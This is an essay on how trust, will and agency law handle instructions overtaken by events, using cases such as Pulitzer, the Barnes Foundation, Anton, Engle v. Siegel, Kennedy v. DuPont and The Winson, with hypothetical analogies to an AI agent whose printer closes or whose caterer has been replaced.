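Trustees thus have a reason to present a change of purpose as a change of method. Illinois guards against this by barring courts from using its deviation section to alter a charitable purpose unless the separate cy-près section would permit it, according to FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 760. Trusts and Fiduciaries § 3/412*.

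Deviation and cy-près still overlap. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, a court could use the code's section on either one to remove an investment restriction that is undermining a charity's purposes, with little practical difference between the two remedies. The overlap seems harmless for investments, since few settlors care about bonds for their own sake.

### Who decides, and when

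Trustees who think a term has become harmful normally have to ask a court before departing from it. They file a petition and notify the people with an interest in the trust, and the judge hears evidence and any objections. Fourteen of the fifteen people who stood to inherit Pulitzer's shares were children, so two special guardians represented the heirs. The children needed someone independent because Pulitzer's three sons were both trustees and company directors, and personally owned the shares that the trust did not.

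A judge may also grant only part of what trustees request. Foley gave the sons general authority to sell but refused to approve the contract they brought him. The trust did not own all of the company, so he had no jurisdiction over the company's dealings. He also objected to directors using a court order to avoid responsibility for a business decision. Other offers had come in since the sons applied, including one from a group of veteran employees, and he left the directors to compare them. An appeal court upheld his decrees without an opinion in *In re the Judicial Settlement of the Account of Proceedings of Pulitzer* (1932).

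A note in Justia's *2021 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2021) describes a 2019 decision under which trustees have a duty to petition the court if they know, or should know, of unanticipated circumstances that justify changing a term. By that rule, trustees who kept a failing newspaper until it went bankrupt could be at fault even though they had followed the will exactly.

The *Restatement (Second)* makes a narrow exception for trustees who reasonably believe there is an emergency and have no opportunity to apply to the court before departing from a term. Foley describes a New York case that comes close to this. A trustee held speculative shares that it had no power to sell until the settlor's widow died. It sold them while she was still alive, and the state's highest court later upheld the sale. The judges thought it could not be right that a trustee must "stand idly by until the trust fund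 has entirely disappeared".

However, they relied mainly on an implied power of sale rather than a general licence to act in emergencies. A trustee that acts first also risks a court disagreeing later. Pulitzer's sons had a few weeks and used them to ask the court, and Foley remarked that they could not have acted on their own. Commercial agents have a separate emergency authority, with different conditions.

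### A son who wanted his money early

The adults in Pulitzer's family all supported the sale, but their support would not have been enough without the losses. Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of the residue of his personal estate, with $10,000 to be paid at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. After collecting the first payment, Adelbert sued the trustees for everything else. No one else had any interest in the money, and English courts would have given it to him because they let an adult who owns property outright take it immediately.

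The Massachusetts court refused. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), Judge Field wrote that "nothing has happened which the testator did not anticipate". The father had known that his son would turn 21 and had planned for it. Adelbert argued that the delay protected him poorly because he was free to sell his interest and his creditors could take it. Field replied that the father's restrictions were valid even though he could have imposed more, and that Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while trustees held it.

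American lawyers generalise the case into a rule that beneficiaries cannot end a trust early, even if they all agree, while that would defeat a material purpose of the settlor. Field contrasted Adelbert's claim with earlier ones that had succeeded. In one, a gap in the will had left a beneficiary owning nearly everything in the trust, an outcome the testator had apparently not contemplated, and the court saw no reason to continue the trust. Adelbert could point only to his own preference, which his father had already overruled.

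### The gallery in Lower Merion

Barnes made his fortune from an antiseptic called Argyrol. In 1922 he set up the Barnes Foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, with an endowment of $6 million and a collection that came to include dozens of paintings by Cézanne. Its charter made it an educational institution, not a museum. Barnes hung works from different periods side by side, along with tools and other objects, to teach students to see what they had in common. His trust deed required that, after he and his wife died, the paintings stay "in exactly the places they are." He admitted visitors only by individual permission and disliked Philadelphia's cultural elite.

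He died in 1951. By 2002 his own restrictions on investment and decades of lawsuits had depleted the endowment. Three Philadelphia foundations, Pew, Lenfest and, to a lesser extent, Annenberg, offered to help raise $150 million. They required the gallery to move into the city and the board to grow from five members to fifteen. The trustees asked the county court to allow both changes.

In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board because he considered the number of trustees an administrative matter. He called the move "far more complex" and wanted proof that it was the least drastic change that would stabilise the foundation. He told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling land and art not displayed in the gallery. A group of students who opposed the move argued that such sales, together with higher admission prices, would erase the deficit.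 The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported Ott's finding that the sales would bring in only $20 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), he agreed in December that the foundation had to move somewhere more accessible to avoid going broke.

Ott also had doubts about the new plan because its fundraising targets were ambitious. But he declined to reopen the case in 2011. Builders were by then at work on the new museum five miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011).

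### What "administrative" can hide

Under a comment in the *Restatement (Second)*, a court may let a charity leave the land its founder gave it when staying has become impracticable, even if he forbade the move. But it may not do so if keeping the institution there was an essential part of his purpose. So the Barnes case depended on whether being in Lower Merion was part of Barnes's purpose or only a means to it.

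The foundation's by-laws give its purpose as promoting education and the appreciation of the fine arts, "and for this purpose" maintaining a gallery in Lower Merion. This wording supports the trustees' case because it presents the gallery as a means to the educational purpose. Barnes never expressly banned a move, and if the trust became impossible to run, he wanted its property to go to an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs. A new building could also reproduce his arrangement of the paintings, which mattered more to his teaching than the location did. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The real meaning of a court battle* defends Ott along these lines and points out that he quoted the educational purpose on the first page of his January opinion.

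Critics can accept all this and still object that the trustees described the purpose too broadly. If the purpose was only to promote art education, nearly everything distinctive about the foundation becomes a means, including the location, the restricted admission and the arrangement of the art on the walls. A court could then change these one at a time as administrative details until the foundation was an ordinary city museum, without the trustees ever having to meet the stricter conditions for changing a purpose.

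Goldman reports that over the 1990s, courts allowed a tour of the Barnes paintings, raised the admission fee from one dollar to five, added an opening day and permitted fundraising events at the gallery. He wanted the collection to move to Philadelphia, where he lived about an eighth of a mile from the new site, but concluded that Barnes would have resisted the move.

Ott's demand for the least drastic change is a sensible protection because it makes trustees show that smaller changes would fail, but it works only if someone tests their figures. Pennsylvania's Attorney General, whose job was to represent the public's interest in the charity, supported the move before the hearings began. Ott complained that the office had "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. The students could take part only as friends of the court, with no clear right to appeal.

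The offer of money also makes the case troubling. The same $150 million without conditions would have rescued the gallery where it stood, so the donors' terms helped create the necessity the court relied on. The lawyer Donald Kramer worries in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court ruling could influence restrictions donors place on bequests* that rich donors will learn to sway courts by offering or withholding funds. Ott could not make anyone give unconditionally, and a bankrupt foundation would not have kept Barnes's arrangement either. The ruling is defensible if the $20 million figure was right, but no party with full rights in the case was there to challenge that figure.

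A later Pennsylvania case shows that calling a provision administrative does not always persuade a court. Girard College, a boarding school in Philadelphia founded under a merchant's will, was spending so much that its board expected its main fund to run out within 25 years. As the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2016) recounts, the board called the residential programme an administrative provision and asked to replace it temporarily with a longer school day, but the court refused. Nonprofit Issues' *School Can't Temporarily Drop Residential, High School Programs* explains that the judges regarded boarding as essential, though the number of boarders could change. The board also had many years to try a smaller change.

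### The only printer

Suppose the firm told its AI agent in January to have the conference programmes printed only by Morel, a printer in Lyon, and Morel goes out of business in August. Trust law does not govern the firm's instruction, so the comparison is only an analogy.

The agent cannot obey the instruction, but the firm still wants 300 printed programmes. What the agent should do next depends on why the firm chose Morel. If old emails show that it chose Morel for being cheap and reliable, any competent printer would do. If the programmes announce unreleased products and Morel had signed a confidentiality agreement, sending the file to another printer could cause the leak the firm was trying to avoid. An email giving the reason would be as useful as Barnes's letter about the summer heat.

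Even if the reason seems obvious, the word "only" means the agent may not choose another printer itself. It should ask someone who can lift the restriction, and include a proposed replacement, its price, the printing deadline, and why it thinks the firm picked Morel. The agent can do this with a message, whereas trustees have to go to court. If the deadline is tonight and nobody replies, the agent could reserve a free-to-cancel slot with another printer and hold back the file until it has an answer.

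If Morel were still in business, a rival's lower price would not justify switching, just as the better sound system did not justify spending the visa money.

The agent might also decide that programmes are only a way of telling guests what is on, and replace them with a page on the conference website. That would save money and remove the need for a printer. But Morel's closure is no reason to stop using printed programmes, and the firm might not find out about the change until 300 guests arrived and asked for one.

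## When the author can no longer be asked: wills and named beneficiaries

A firm that wants only Morel to print its programmes can explain why if asked, but a will takes effect only after the testator, the person who made it, has died. Pulitzer was also dead when his newspapers failed, but he could not have changed his instructions after 1911, so nobody could infer anything from their staying the same. A testator can change a will until death or the loss of mental capacity. If circumstances changed while the testator could still change the will, and the will stayed the same, the testator may have chosen to leave it alone, forgotten about it, or never learned of the change.

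A long time can pass between making a will and dying. Hirsch (2009) writes in *Text and Time* that, at least before the nineteenth century, people in Britain and America usually put off making their wills until death was near. Those wills were hasty but up to date. People now tend to make them in the prime of life, and decades of marriages, sales and deaths may follow. Late Roman law once dealt with this by cancelling every will after ten years.

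Judges have been slow to update wills because testators can so easily do it themselves. Hirsch thinks a court's decision to intervene should depend on friction, his term for how hard it was for the testator to make the change. A woman fatally stabbed by her nephew presumably no longer wants him to inherit, but she has no time to see a lawyer. Someone with dementia may live for years but cannot legally sign a new will, and in 2009 only six American states let a guardian rewrite the existing one with a court's approval. Hirsch favours intervention in such cases if the testator's wishes are reasonably clear. He is less sure about people who could have changed their wills and did not.

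### A duplex in Iowa

Mary Anton and her husband Herbert built a duplex, a building with two homes, on land that Herbert's daughter, Gretchen Coy, had transferred to them. Herbert died in 1976. In 1981 Mary made a will that left half of the duplex to Gretchen and half to her own son, Robert. She left everything else to Robert and her daughter, Nancy.

Justice Appel recounts in *In Re Estate of Anton* (2007) that a serious car accident in 1986 put Mary in nursing homes for the rest of her life. She gave Nancy a durable power of attorney, which let Nancy manage her affairs even if Mary lost mental capacity. In 1998 the two discussed selling the family home to pay for Mary's care. The nursing home's staff then told Nancy that talk of money distressed her mother, so Nancy stopped raising it and sold Mary's assets one by one.

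By 2003 only the duplex was left. When Nancy put it up for sale, Gretchen's son called and said the will gave half of it to his mother. Nancy took it off the market and consulted a lawyer, who told her she had the power to sell it. He also mentioned a family trust that could pay for Mary's care, but the bank that ran the trust preferred that Nancy sell everything else first. She sold the duplex in August for $133,263 after costs. Mary died in December, apparently without learning of the sale, and $104,317.38 of the money remained.

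Gretchen claimed half of the proceeds, but Nancy, now the executor, refused. The traditional rule supported Nancy. Under the doctrine of ademption, a gift of a particular thing fails if the thing is no longer in the estate at death. Most courts have applied an identity rule, checking only whether the estate still contains the thing and ignoring what the testator wanted. Since Mary no longer owned the duplex when she died, Gretchen would get nothing, and the cash would pass with the rest of the estate to Robert and Nancy.

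Nobody showed that Nancy had done anything improper, but the identity rule would have let her profit from a sale she had made herself. The Kansas Supreme Court had warned in 1975 that an agent who disliked a beneficiary could destroy a gift by selling it.

### Knowing about the sale

Iowa's highest court had already relaxed the identity rule for events outside a testator's control. In 1963 it preserved a gift of land even though a guardian had sold the land without the incompetent owner's knowledge. In 1973 it gave a man the insurance money for a Buick his brother had left him, because the crash that destroyed the car also killed the brother. In Anton's case, the court had to decide whether to treat a sale under a power of attorney the same way.

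Two lower courts had ruled against Gretchen, partly because Mary preferred selling her assets to leaving the nursing home. Appel accepted that Mary might well have agreed to the sale if Nancy had asked her, but he thought this was the wrong question. A gift fails if the testator knows about the sale, understands how it affects the will, and passes up an opportunity to change the will. Mary had no such opportunity, because in August 2003 she was either incompetent to make a new will or competent but unaware that the duplex had been sold. A general conversation five years earlier was not enough, since most people "would not run down to the lawyer's office" over something that might never happen.

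This seems right, because agreeing to sell a house is different from agreeing to disinherit the person who was going to receive it. Mary could have wanted to pay for her care and still give Gretchen a share of whatever was left.

The opposing argument is that Mary chose Nancy as her agent, so Nancy's acts were legally Mary's. An Iowa statute makes an agent's acts bind the principal's heirs as if the principal were competent. Appel replied that the statute protects the buyer of the duplex but does not determine who inherits the money from the sale. Iowa State University's *Court decides ademption case* describes the sale as involuntary for Mary. That word is slightly odd for a sale her chosen agent made with full authority, but it fits the court's focus on what Mary herself knew.

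Courts in Ohio and Nebraska had gone the other way. Their legislatures had preserved a gift in a will when a guardian sold the property, but had not mentioned agents, and the judges declined to extend the rule to them. In the Ohio case, the will had left the house to the same agent who sold it, and the court ruled four to three that the agent lost the inheritance.

Gretchen received $52,158.69, half of what remained. She had no claim to the money already spent on Mary's care.

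### Replacing the rule with a search for intent

The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on wills and estates, moves further from the identity rule. In one example from the official comment, reproduced in *Section 2-606. Nonademption of Specific Devises* (2015), a woman leaves someone "my 1984 Ford", sells it, buys a Buick, and later replaces the Buick with a Chrysler. The beneficiary gets the Chrysler. If she had instead put the money from the Ford into a mutual fund, the beneficiary would have no right to the fund under this rule, which covers only replacements.

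Another provision covers property left in a will that disappears without a replacement. The beneficiary can claim its value by proving that the testator did not intend the gift to fail, or that its failure would be inconsistent with the will's overall plan. Suppose a man leaves his son a diamond ring and his daughter a diamond brooch, and a burglar steals the ring. The son could probably claim its value, since his father evidently meant to treat both children alike. But if a woman leaves someone a Manet and then donates it to a museum, the donation suggests that she changed her mind.

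The original provision gave the beneficiary the value of the gift unless the facts showed that the testator had wanted the gift to fail. Lawyers found this confusing, and five of the first seven states to enact the section left it out. A 1997 amendment put the burden of proof on the beneficiary. Hirsch reported in 2009 that no state had adopted the amended version, but Maine has since adopted it, as the Maine Legislature's *Nonademption of specific devises* shows.

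The code also covers sales like Nancy's. If an agent with a durable power of attorney sells the property of someone who has lost capacity, the beneficiary can claim the full net price, even if the agent has spent some of it. The code presumes incapacity in such cases. Gretchen's half would have been $66,631.50, although Mary's estate may not have had enough left to pay both Gretchen and Robert in full.

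Rules that favor the beneficiary make more work for the executor. Hardin and Jones (2015), in *Uniform Probate Code Section 2-606*, advised North Carolina's law reform commission that executors would have to trace old sales without records and value things that no longer exist. A careful executor might ask a court for a ruling whenever an item listed in the will was missing. They saw merit in their state's existing rule, under which a gift fails if the testator got rid of the property voluntarily, but the beneficiary gets whatever replaced it if the loss was involuntary. For example, the insurance payment for a burned yacht goes to the person who would have received the yacht.

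That rule needs less evidence than a general search for intent, and it would have given Gretchen the same result as in Iowa. But it gives the wrong result for the Ford, since somebody who trades in a car acts voluntarily and probably hasn't thought about the will.

Even a detailed rule meant to carry out people's wishes can fail to do so. Under one part of section 2-606, if the testator sold the property and the buyer still owes some of the price, the beneficiary gets the unpaid balance. Bennardo objects in *Death and Debts* that this makes the size of the gift depend on how much the buyer has already paid, which has nothing to do with what the testator wanted.

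### The Copenhagen hotel fire

In Anton's case the will clearly favoured Gretchen, and the dispute was over whether a later sale had cancelled her gift. A court's task is harder when the will contains no answer.

Albert and Judith Siegel and their two children died as a result of a hotel fire in Copenhagen in September 1973. The couple had made matching wills in 1964. Under each will, if the whole family died in a common accident or within thirty days of one another, most of the property would go in equal shares to Albert's mother, Rose Siegel, and Judith's mother, Ida Engle. But Rose had died in about 1967, and neither will provided for that.

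Under a New Jersey statute, when a will leaves the remainder of an estate to several people and one dies before the testator, the others normally take that person's share. Two lower courts therefore gave Ida everything. Albert's brother and sister appealed.

In *Engle v. Siegel*, Justice Mountain (1977) ruled for them using the doctrine of probable intent, which New Jersey's highest court had introduced in 1962. Until then, judges there had looked for the meaning of the words in a will, not for what the testator "was minded to say". Under the doctrine, a court asks what the testator would most likely have wanted in the situation that arose. Judges elsewhere use a similar idea when they change the terms of a trust.

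Mountain first had to establish that the couple had overlooked Rose's death rather than deliberately left it out. The wills named substitutes for many other beneficiaries in case they died early. He reasoned that people this careful would also have named substitutes for the two mothers if the point had come up.

He then turned to evidence from outside the wills. The lawyer who drafted them testified from memory and from his notes of the meeting. He had asked the couple what should happen if the whole family died together, and Albert, answering for both of them, had said to "split it down the middle" so that each of their families got half. The lawyer told them that "family" was too broad a term for a will. They talked it over again and named their mothers.

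Finally, Mountain put himself in the couple's place. They had named the mothers because the lawyer wanted precise words, but they still wanted to divide the property between the families. Nearly all of the property had come from Albert's earnings, so it was even less likely that they wanted his relatives to get nothing. Ida received half of each estate, and Albert's brother and sister shared the other half.

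### Second-guessing the dead

Justice Clifford dissented. He thought a court should look for probable intent only when the words of a will are ambiguous, and "Rose Siegel" and "Ida Engle" were clear. The legislature had passed its statute for this very situation. Albert had lived for six years after his mother's death and could have changed his will. Clifford saw no reason for the court to "gratuitously second guess him".

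The six years would be good evidence of a choice if Albert had known that Ida would now get everything, but few people know what a statute does with a dead beneficiary's share. Justice Sullivan, who agreed with the result for a different reason, suggested that the couple changed nothing because they already understood the clause to mean the two families. Under Appel's test in Anton's case, too, silence counts against a beneficiary only when the testator understood what had changed.

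Clifford's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Hirsch points out that a testator who wrote an ambiguous phrase at least meant something by it, but one who never considered a situation had no intention about it for a court to find. The court has to infer what the testator would have wanted, and it can make a mistake or believe a liar. The chance of a favourable inference also encourages disappointed relatives to sue.

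The evidence in *Engle* was unusually good, because it came from a lawyer who had notes of the conversation and no apparent stake in the money. Even so, it covered only part of what the court decided. "Split it down the middle" is a good reason to give half to the Siegel side, but Albert never mentioned which Siegels should have it. Mountain considered it obvious that the brother and sister were the family. He was probably right, though the opinion doesn't show how Albert got on with either of them.

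Without the lawyer's notes, the court would have had little to go on except the wills and what New Jersey judges call "common human impulses". Relying on those impulses comes close to asking what most people want, and lawmakers can settle that more easily with a general rule. But general rules are often guesses too. Hirsch complains that lawmakers have written rules for dead beneficiaries and missing property without finding out what testators prefer, and he would like them to run surveys.

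New Jersey's courts continued to look for the testator's probable intent. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1985) agreed with a trial judge that a statute could not save a gift, but faulted the judge for not then looking for that intent.

### The wrong name on the form

Most people also leave instructions outside their wills, by naming someone on a form to receive a pension, savings plan or life insurance policy when they die. William Kennedy, an employee of the chemical company DuPont, signed such a form for his savings plan in 1974, naming only his wife, Liv. They divorced in 1994, and the decree removed all her rights to his retirement benefits, but William never changed the form. He died in 2001, and DuPont paid Liv about $400,000.

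William's daughter Kari, as executor of his estate, sued DuPont and the plan's administrator. A lower court ruled that Liv could not legally give up her benefits in this way. In *Kennedy v. Plan Administrator for DuPont Savings & Investment Plan* (2009), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Kari. Justice Souter wrote for the Court that the law did not forbid Liv's waiver, but that the administrator had been right to ignore it.

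The reason was that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, requires administrators to act "in accordance with the documents and instruments governing the plan". The plan's documents promised payment to the person the employee had properly named. They also gave William an easy way to name someone else and Liv a way to decline the money, but neither of them had done so.

Souter might have had trouble reconstructing William's wishes anyway. William did sign a new form naming Kari as beneficiary of his pension, a separate DuPont plan. Perhaps he thought this form also covered the savings, or that the divorce had already dealt with them. He may also have been content for Liv to have them, though that is less likely. The form shows both that he knew how to change a beneficiary and that he wanted Kari to have at least some of his money.

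### The case for following the form

The strictness of the *Kennedy* rule is easier to defend because benefits offices have to apply it. In *Engle*, judges chose between two families after a witness had given evidence. In *Kennedy*, the US Supreme Court was deciding what a benefits office should do with a form, a claim from an ex-wife and a letter from a daughter. If waivers outside the plan's documents counted, the office would have to collect divorce papers, work out whether they covered this plan, and decide whether the person who signed them did so knowingly and voluntarily, all without a judge's powers or training.

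Whichever claimant it paid, the administrator would also risk having to pay the other as well if it had chosen wrongly. It could protect itself by sending every doubtful case to court, as Kari's side suggested, but Souter objected that administrators could then no longer read their instructions in the documents and pay without a judge's help. Every beneficiary would wait longer, including those whose claims nobody disputed.

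The law makes one exception. An administrator must obey a divorce court's order to pay benefits to, for example, a former spouse or a child if the order specifies the plan, the people, the amounts or how to calculate them, and the period it covers. This works because an administrator can check the order against a list of required details without asking what anyone meant. The Kennedys' decree did not qualify because it took away Liv's rights without giving them to anyone else.

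Souter left open whether the estate could sue Liv for the money after the plan paid her. In 2006 a Michigan court had let a similar claim go ahead, reasoning that an ex-wife's earlier agreement could stop her from keeping what the plan had to pay her. If such claims are possible, the administrator can follow the form quickly and a court can correct the result later. That would make the rule much less harsh, although the estate would have to pay for a lawsuit and Liv might have spent the money by then. Souter also declined to decide whether a beneficiary who murders the employee still gets paid.

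The weak point of the argument is its assumption that people know they have to change the form. Washington State had a law that automatically removed a divorced spouse as beneficiary, presumably because legislators thought most divorced people would want this. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the law could not apply to plans covered by ERISA. Hirsch argues that legal rules should often match what people already assume they are, because people who are mistaken about the law do not know that they need to act. If most employees think a divorce removes their former spouse from the form, a strict rule will keep producing results they did not want. It would help if the administrator wrote to employees after a divorce to ask whether they wanted to keep the same beneficiary, which the *Kennedy* rule does not prevent.

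Courts have read the decision broadly. *Boyd v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* describes it as a "broad endorsement" of the rule that administrators follow the plan's documents.

### The caterer that the firm replaced

Suppose the firm told its AI agent in January to pay Roche, a caterer in Lyon, 15,000 euros on 1 September. In June the events manager hired another caterer, Bonnet, but nobody edited the instruction. On 30 August the agent finds an email in which the manager thanks Bonnet for agreeing to cater the conference. Applying these cases to the agent is again an inference.

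Under the reasoning in *Kennedy*, the agent should pay Roche, whose name is on the instruction. But much of that reasoning depends on conditions that do not hold here. William was dead, while the firm can answer a message. The benefits office had to apply a uniform procedure to many employees, while the agent works for one firm and has two days left. DuPont's plan explained exactly how to change a beneficiary, but the firm may never have told its staff that the agent would keep following the January text until somebody edited it.

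The firm's failure to edit the instruction is therefore poor evidence that it still wants to pay Roche. The events manager may not know that the instruction exists, just as Mary Anton did not know that Nancy had sold the duplex. If the manager had read the instruction in July and deliberately left it unchanged, the agent would have good reason to pay.

The agent should not pay Bonnet either. The email does not show that the firm owes Bonnet 15,000 euros, or that it owes Roche nothing. Roche may be due a cancellation fee, or may still be supplying the coffee. A fraudster would also send an email announcing a new caterer, followed by one with new bank details. An agent that redirects payments whenever it finds a plausible message is easy to defraud, which is a strong argument for ignoring documents outside the file, as the benefits office does.

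So the email is a good enough reason to hold the payment for a day and ask, but not to send the money to someone else. The agent could pay Bonnet if the firm kept a register of approved payments and the finance department had replaced Roche's entry with one for Bonnet, giving the amount and the date. Like the administrator with a qualifying court order, the agent could then check the entry rather than guess what anyone wanted.

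The agent's message should name both caterers and ask whether the firm still owes Roche anything. If the agent just writes, "Shall I go ahead with the catering payment?", a busy manager who is thinking of Bonnet may say yes, and the money will go to Roche.

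## Acting when the principal cannot be reached: tomatoes, furs and wheat

Agency of necessity gives an agent authority to go beyond their instructions in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal, the person they act for. For example, someone looking after another person's goods may be cut off from the owner by war, or the goods may rot before a reply can arrive.

An AI agent's position is more like a human agent's than like a trustee's or a contracting party's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program cannot agree to anything in the legal sense, so agency rules apply to it only by analogy.

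Under English law, someone who does another person an unrequested favour is not normally entitled to payment. In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption quoted Lord Justice Bowen's 1886 explanation: "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Ships' masters were an important exception because they could be weeks away from the owners of the ship and its cargo. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* quotes a judge's list of their emergency powers, which included selling the ship, borrowing against it and, in some cases, disposing of the cargo.

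### The railway that did not ask

The Great Western Railway agreed to carry Springer's tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather held the ship in the islands for three days, according to LawTeacher's *An agency may arise by necessity contract law essay*. The company decided the tomatoes would not survive the rest of the journey and sold them without asking Springer. He sued, and the company lost in the Court of Appeal because it could have asked him first (*B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company*, Lloyd's Law Reports, 1920).

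The company may well have been right that the tomatoes had to be sold quickly. But Springer might have known a buyer near Weymouth, or preferred to gamble on a high price in London for whatever survived. Even if he had decided to sell, he could have chosen the buyer and the price. In *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a High Court of Australia case, a barrister cited *Springer* for the principle that owners must have the chance to decide how to deal with their own goods.

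### Furs that could wait

Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock were holding furs for a buyer called Prager when the First World War cut off their contact with him. They sold the furs at a profit. When the war ended and Prager asked for his furs, they said they had sold them as his agents of necessity.

Unlike the railway, the dealers in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924) could not have asked their principal for instructions. They still lost, because Mr Justice McCardie found neither necessity nor good faith. Furs keep for years in proper storage, these were rising in value, and Prager was willing to wait for them. An agent of necessity must also act honestly in the principal's interest, but the dealers had sold the furs for their own benefit.

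McCardie said that an expanding society needs an expanding common law, and lawyers later cited his judgment as having extended agency of necessity. He objected to how these dealers had used Prager's absence as an opportunity, not to the doctrine itself.

A forwarding agent called Rudert was in a better position in August 1914. According to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he had received eggs that a British company had bought in Bessarabia, and the outbreak of war prevented him from sending them on to England. He had them auctioned about six days later and took charge of the money. Eggs spoil, so waiting for the war to end would have left the company with nothing. If Rudert kept the proceeds for the company, the sale looks like a proper use of emergency authority.

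### A ship leaves Batavia

In the Australian case, the ship's master had much less time to act than the fur dealers. The *Mangola* left Sydney in December 1941 with flour for Singapore and goods for more than a hundred other customers. Naval authorities ordered it to Batavia (now Jakarta) instead, where it arrived on 8 February 1942. Singapore fell a week later. On 19 February the master gave up hope of unloading, and the naval authorities told him to leave for Australia.

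He was not allowed to use the ship's radio. He asked at the naval office whether he could send a message to Sydney, and an officer told him, wrongly, that the armed services had taken over all communications. He sailed two days later without contacting the flour's owner. The shipping company then charged the owner £795 3s 7d for bringing the flour back.

The company had already lost a case about other goods on the same voyage, partly because Chief Justice Jordan of New South Wales thought a more diligent master could have obtained instructions. After hearing fuller evidence in the flour case, Jordan thought it ludicrous that the master should have waited to learn the owners' wishes before running for shelter. In the High Court of Australia, Chief Justice Latham said the master had no need to ask before 19 February, because until then he reasonably hoped to unload at Batavia, which the contract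 already allowed.

Latham was in the minority. The other four judges held that the master had sailed to save the ship and everything on it, not the flour in particular, so the flour's owner did not have to pay for the return voyage. This seems fair, because the ship would have had to flee even if it had been empty. The judges disagreed about who should pay for the voyage, but nobody thought the master should have stayed in Batavia and risked being bombed.

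### Wheat in Manila

The *Winson* was carrying wheat to India for the Food Corporation of India, a state enterprise, when it ran onto a reef in the South China Sea on 21 January 1975. Rose's *From Bailment to Bailment* puts the reef 420 miles from Manila. The next day, a professional salvage company, China Pacific, agreed to try to save the ship and its cargo. It took 15,429 tonnes of wheat to Manila in six loads. The wheat would have spoiled quickly in the open, so the company stored it in a warehouse and on another ship.

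They asked the cargo owner on 25 February to take delivery of the wheat as it arrived. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* reports that they got no reply, although the owner knew where the wheat was and why. On 24 April the cargo owner received notice that the shipowner was abandoning the voyage. The cargo owner accepted that it had to pay for storage after that date but refused to pay for the earlier weeks. The House of Lords' *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981) gives the amount in dispute as $110,982.

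The salvors won. They were bailees, meaning they held goods belonging to someone else. In *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, Lord Diplock reasoned that a bailee must protect the goods as a person of ordinary prudence would protect their own. A bailee who does so can charge the owner the reasonable cost, because it would be unjust to require someone to spend money on another person's wheat and then refuse to pay them back.

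The cargo owner argued that the salvors had authority only if they could not reach it, and it had never been out of contact. Diplock replied that this condition applies to someone who commits the owner to a contract with a third party. The salvors had rented the storage in their own name and were personally liable for the bills. They claimed only reimbursement, and for that it was enough that the owner had given them no instructions.

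Much of what lawyers had called agency of necessity therefore had little to do with agency. In an 1874 case that Sumption recounts, Mr Swaffield sent his horse by train and failed to collect it. He refused to give instructions unless the railway accepted responsibility for all the costs. The railway paid for a stable for four months, then took the horse to his farm and sued him for the bill. It won, although there had been no emergency and Swaffield was easy to find. Sumption notes that a leading textbook doubts whether agency of necessity is a coherent doctrine.

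His own case concerned a tanker, the *Kos*, whose owners ended its hire because the charterers had not paid. The charterers' cargo was still on board and took 2.64 days to remove. The two sides exchanged messages throughout, so the owners could hardly claim they had been unable to ask. They still recovered the market rate for the ship's time. Most of the judges relied on a clause in the contract, but Sumption thought the law of bailment led to the same result.

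### When an agent may act without asking

Someone who wants to bind an absent principal to a sale or another contract has to meet stricter conditions than the salvors did. An Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters describes this kind of agency as rare, and courts are careful with it because the principal never agreed to the deal. The cases support four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a real necessity. The principal will suffer serious harm unless somebody acts soon. Rotting tomatoes can create one, but furs that are gaining value do not.
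2. The agent has no practicable way to get instructions in time. The railway failed on this point.
3. The agent acts in good faith and in the principal's interest. The fur dealers acted in their own.
4. The action is reasonable in the circumstances. When wartime rules prevented the steamer *Argos* from landing petroleum at Le Havre, its master took the cargo back to London. The judges found in 1873 that this was the best and cheapest way of returning it to its owner.

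The second condition does much to prevent misuse of the others. People who stand to gain from a sale can easily persuade themselves that it is urgent and good for the owner, and talking to the owner would quickly test that belief. Trustees face a similar check, because they have to ask a court unless their own narrow emergency exception applies.

### Authority that grows and shrinks

American law treats an emergency as part of a wider question about what the principal would want. Under section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a 1958 summary of the law, agents may do only what they can reasonably infer the principal wants. They must infer this from the principal's words and conduct and from the facts they know, or should know, when they act.

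Section 47 applies this to emergencies. If the instructions do not cover an unforeseen situation and it is impracticable to contact the principal, the agent may do what seems reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives much the same rule. An older treatise, Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, goes further and lets an emergency override an express instruction. In its example, a factor (an agent who sells goods for other people) has been told to sell at a particular price. If the goods are about to perish, the factor may sell them for less to avoid a greater loss.

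The power can also be a duty. According to Putney's *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, an agent with general authority who meets an emergency must protect the principal's interests, and the extra authority ends when the emergency does. For example, an agent who may sell a cargo of fish because a freezer has failed may not keep selling fish after the emergency is over.

Under Section 109, an agent's authority ends or is suspended if the value of the property or business conditions change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. Suppose a landowner tells an agent in January to sell a field for 50,000 euros. In March the town announces that it will build a railway station next to the field, and the field's value rises to 200,000 euros. The landowner has not withdrawn the instruction and may not have heard the news. But an agent who knows about the station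 can no longer rely on the instruction to justify selling for 50,000 euros.

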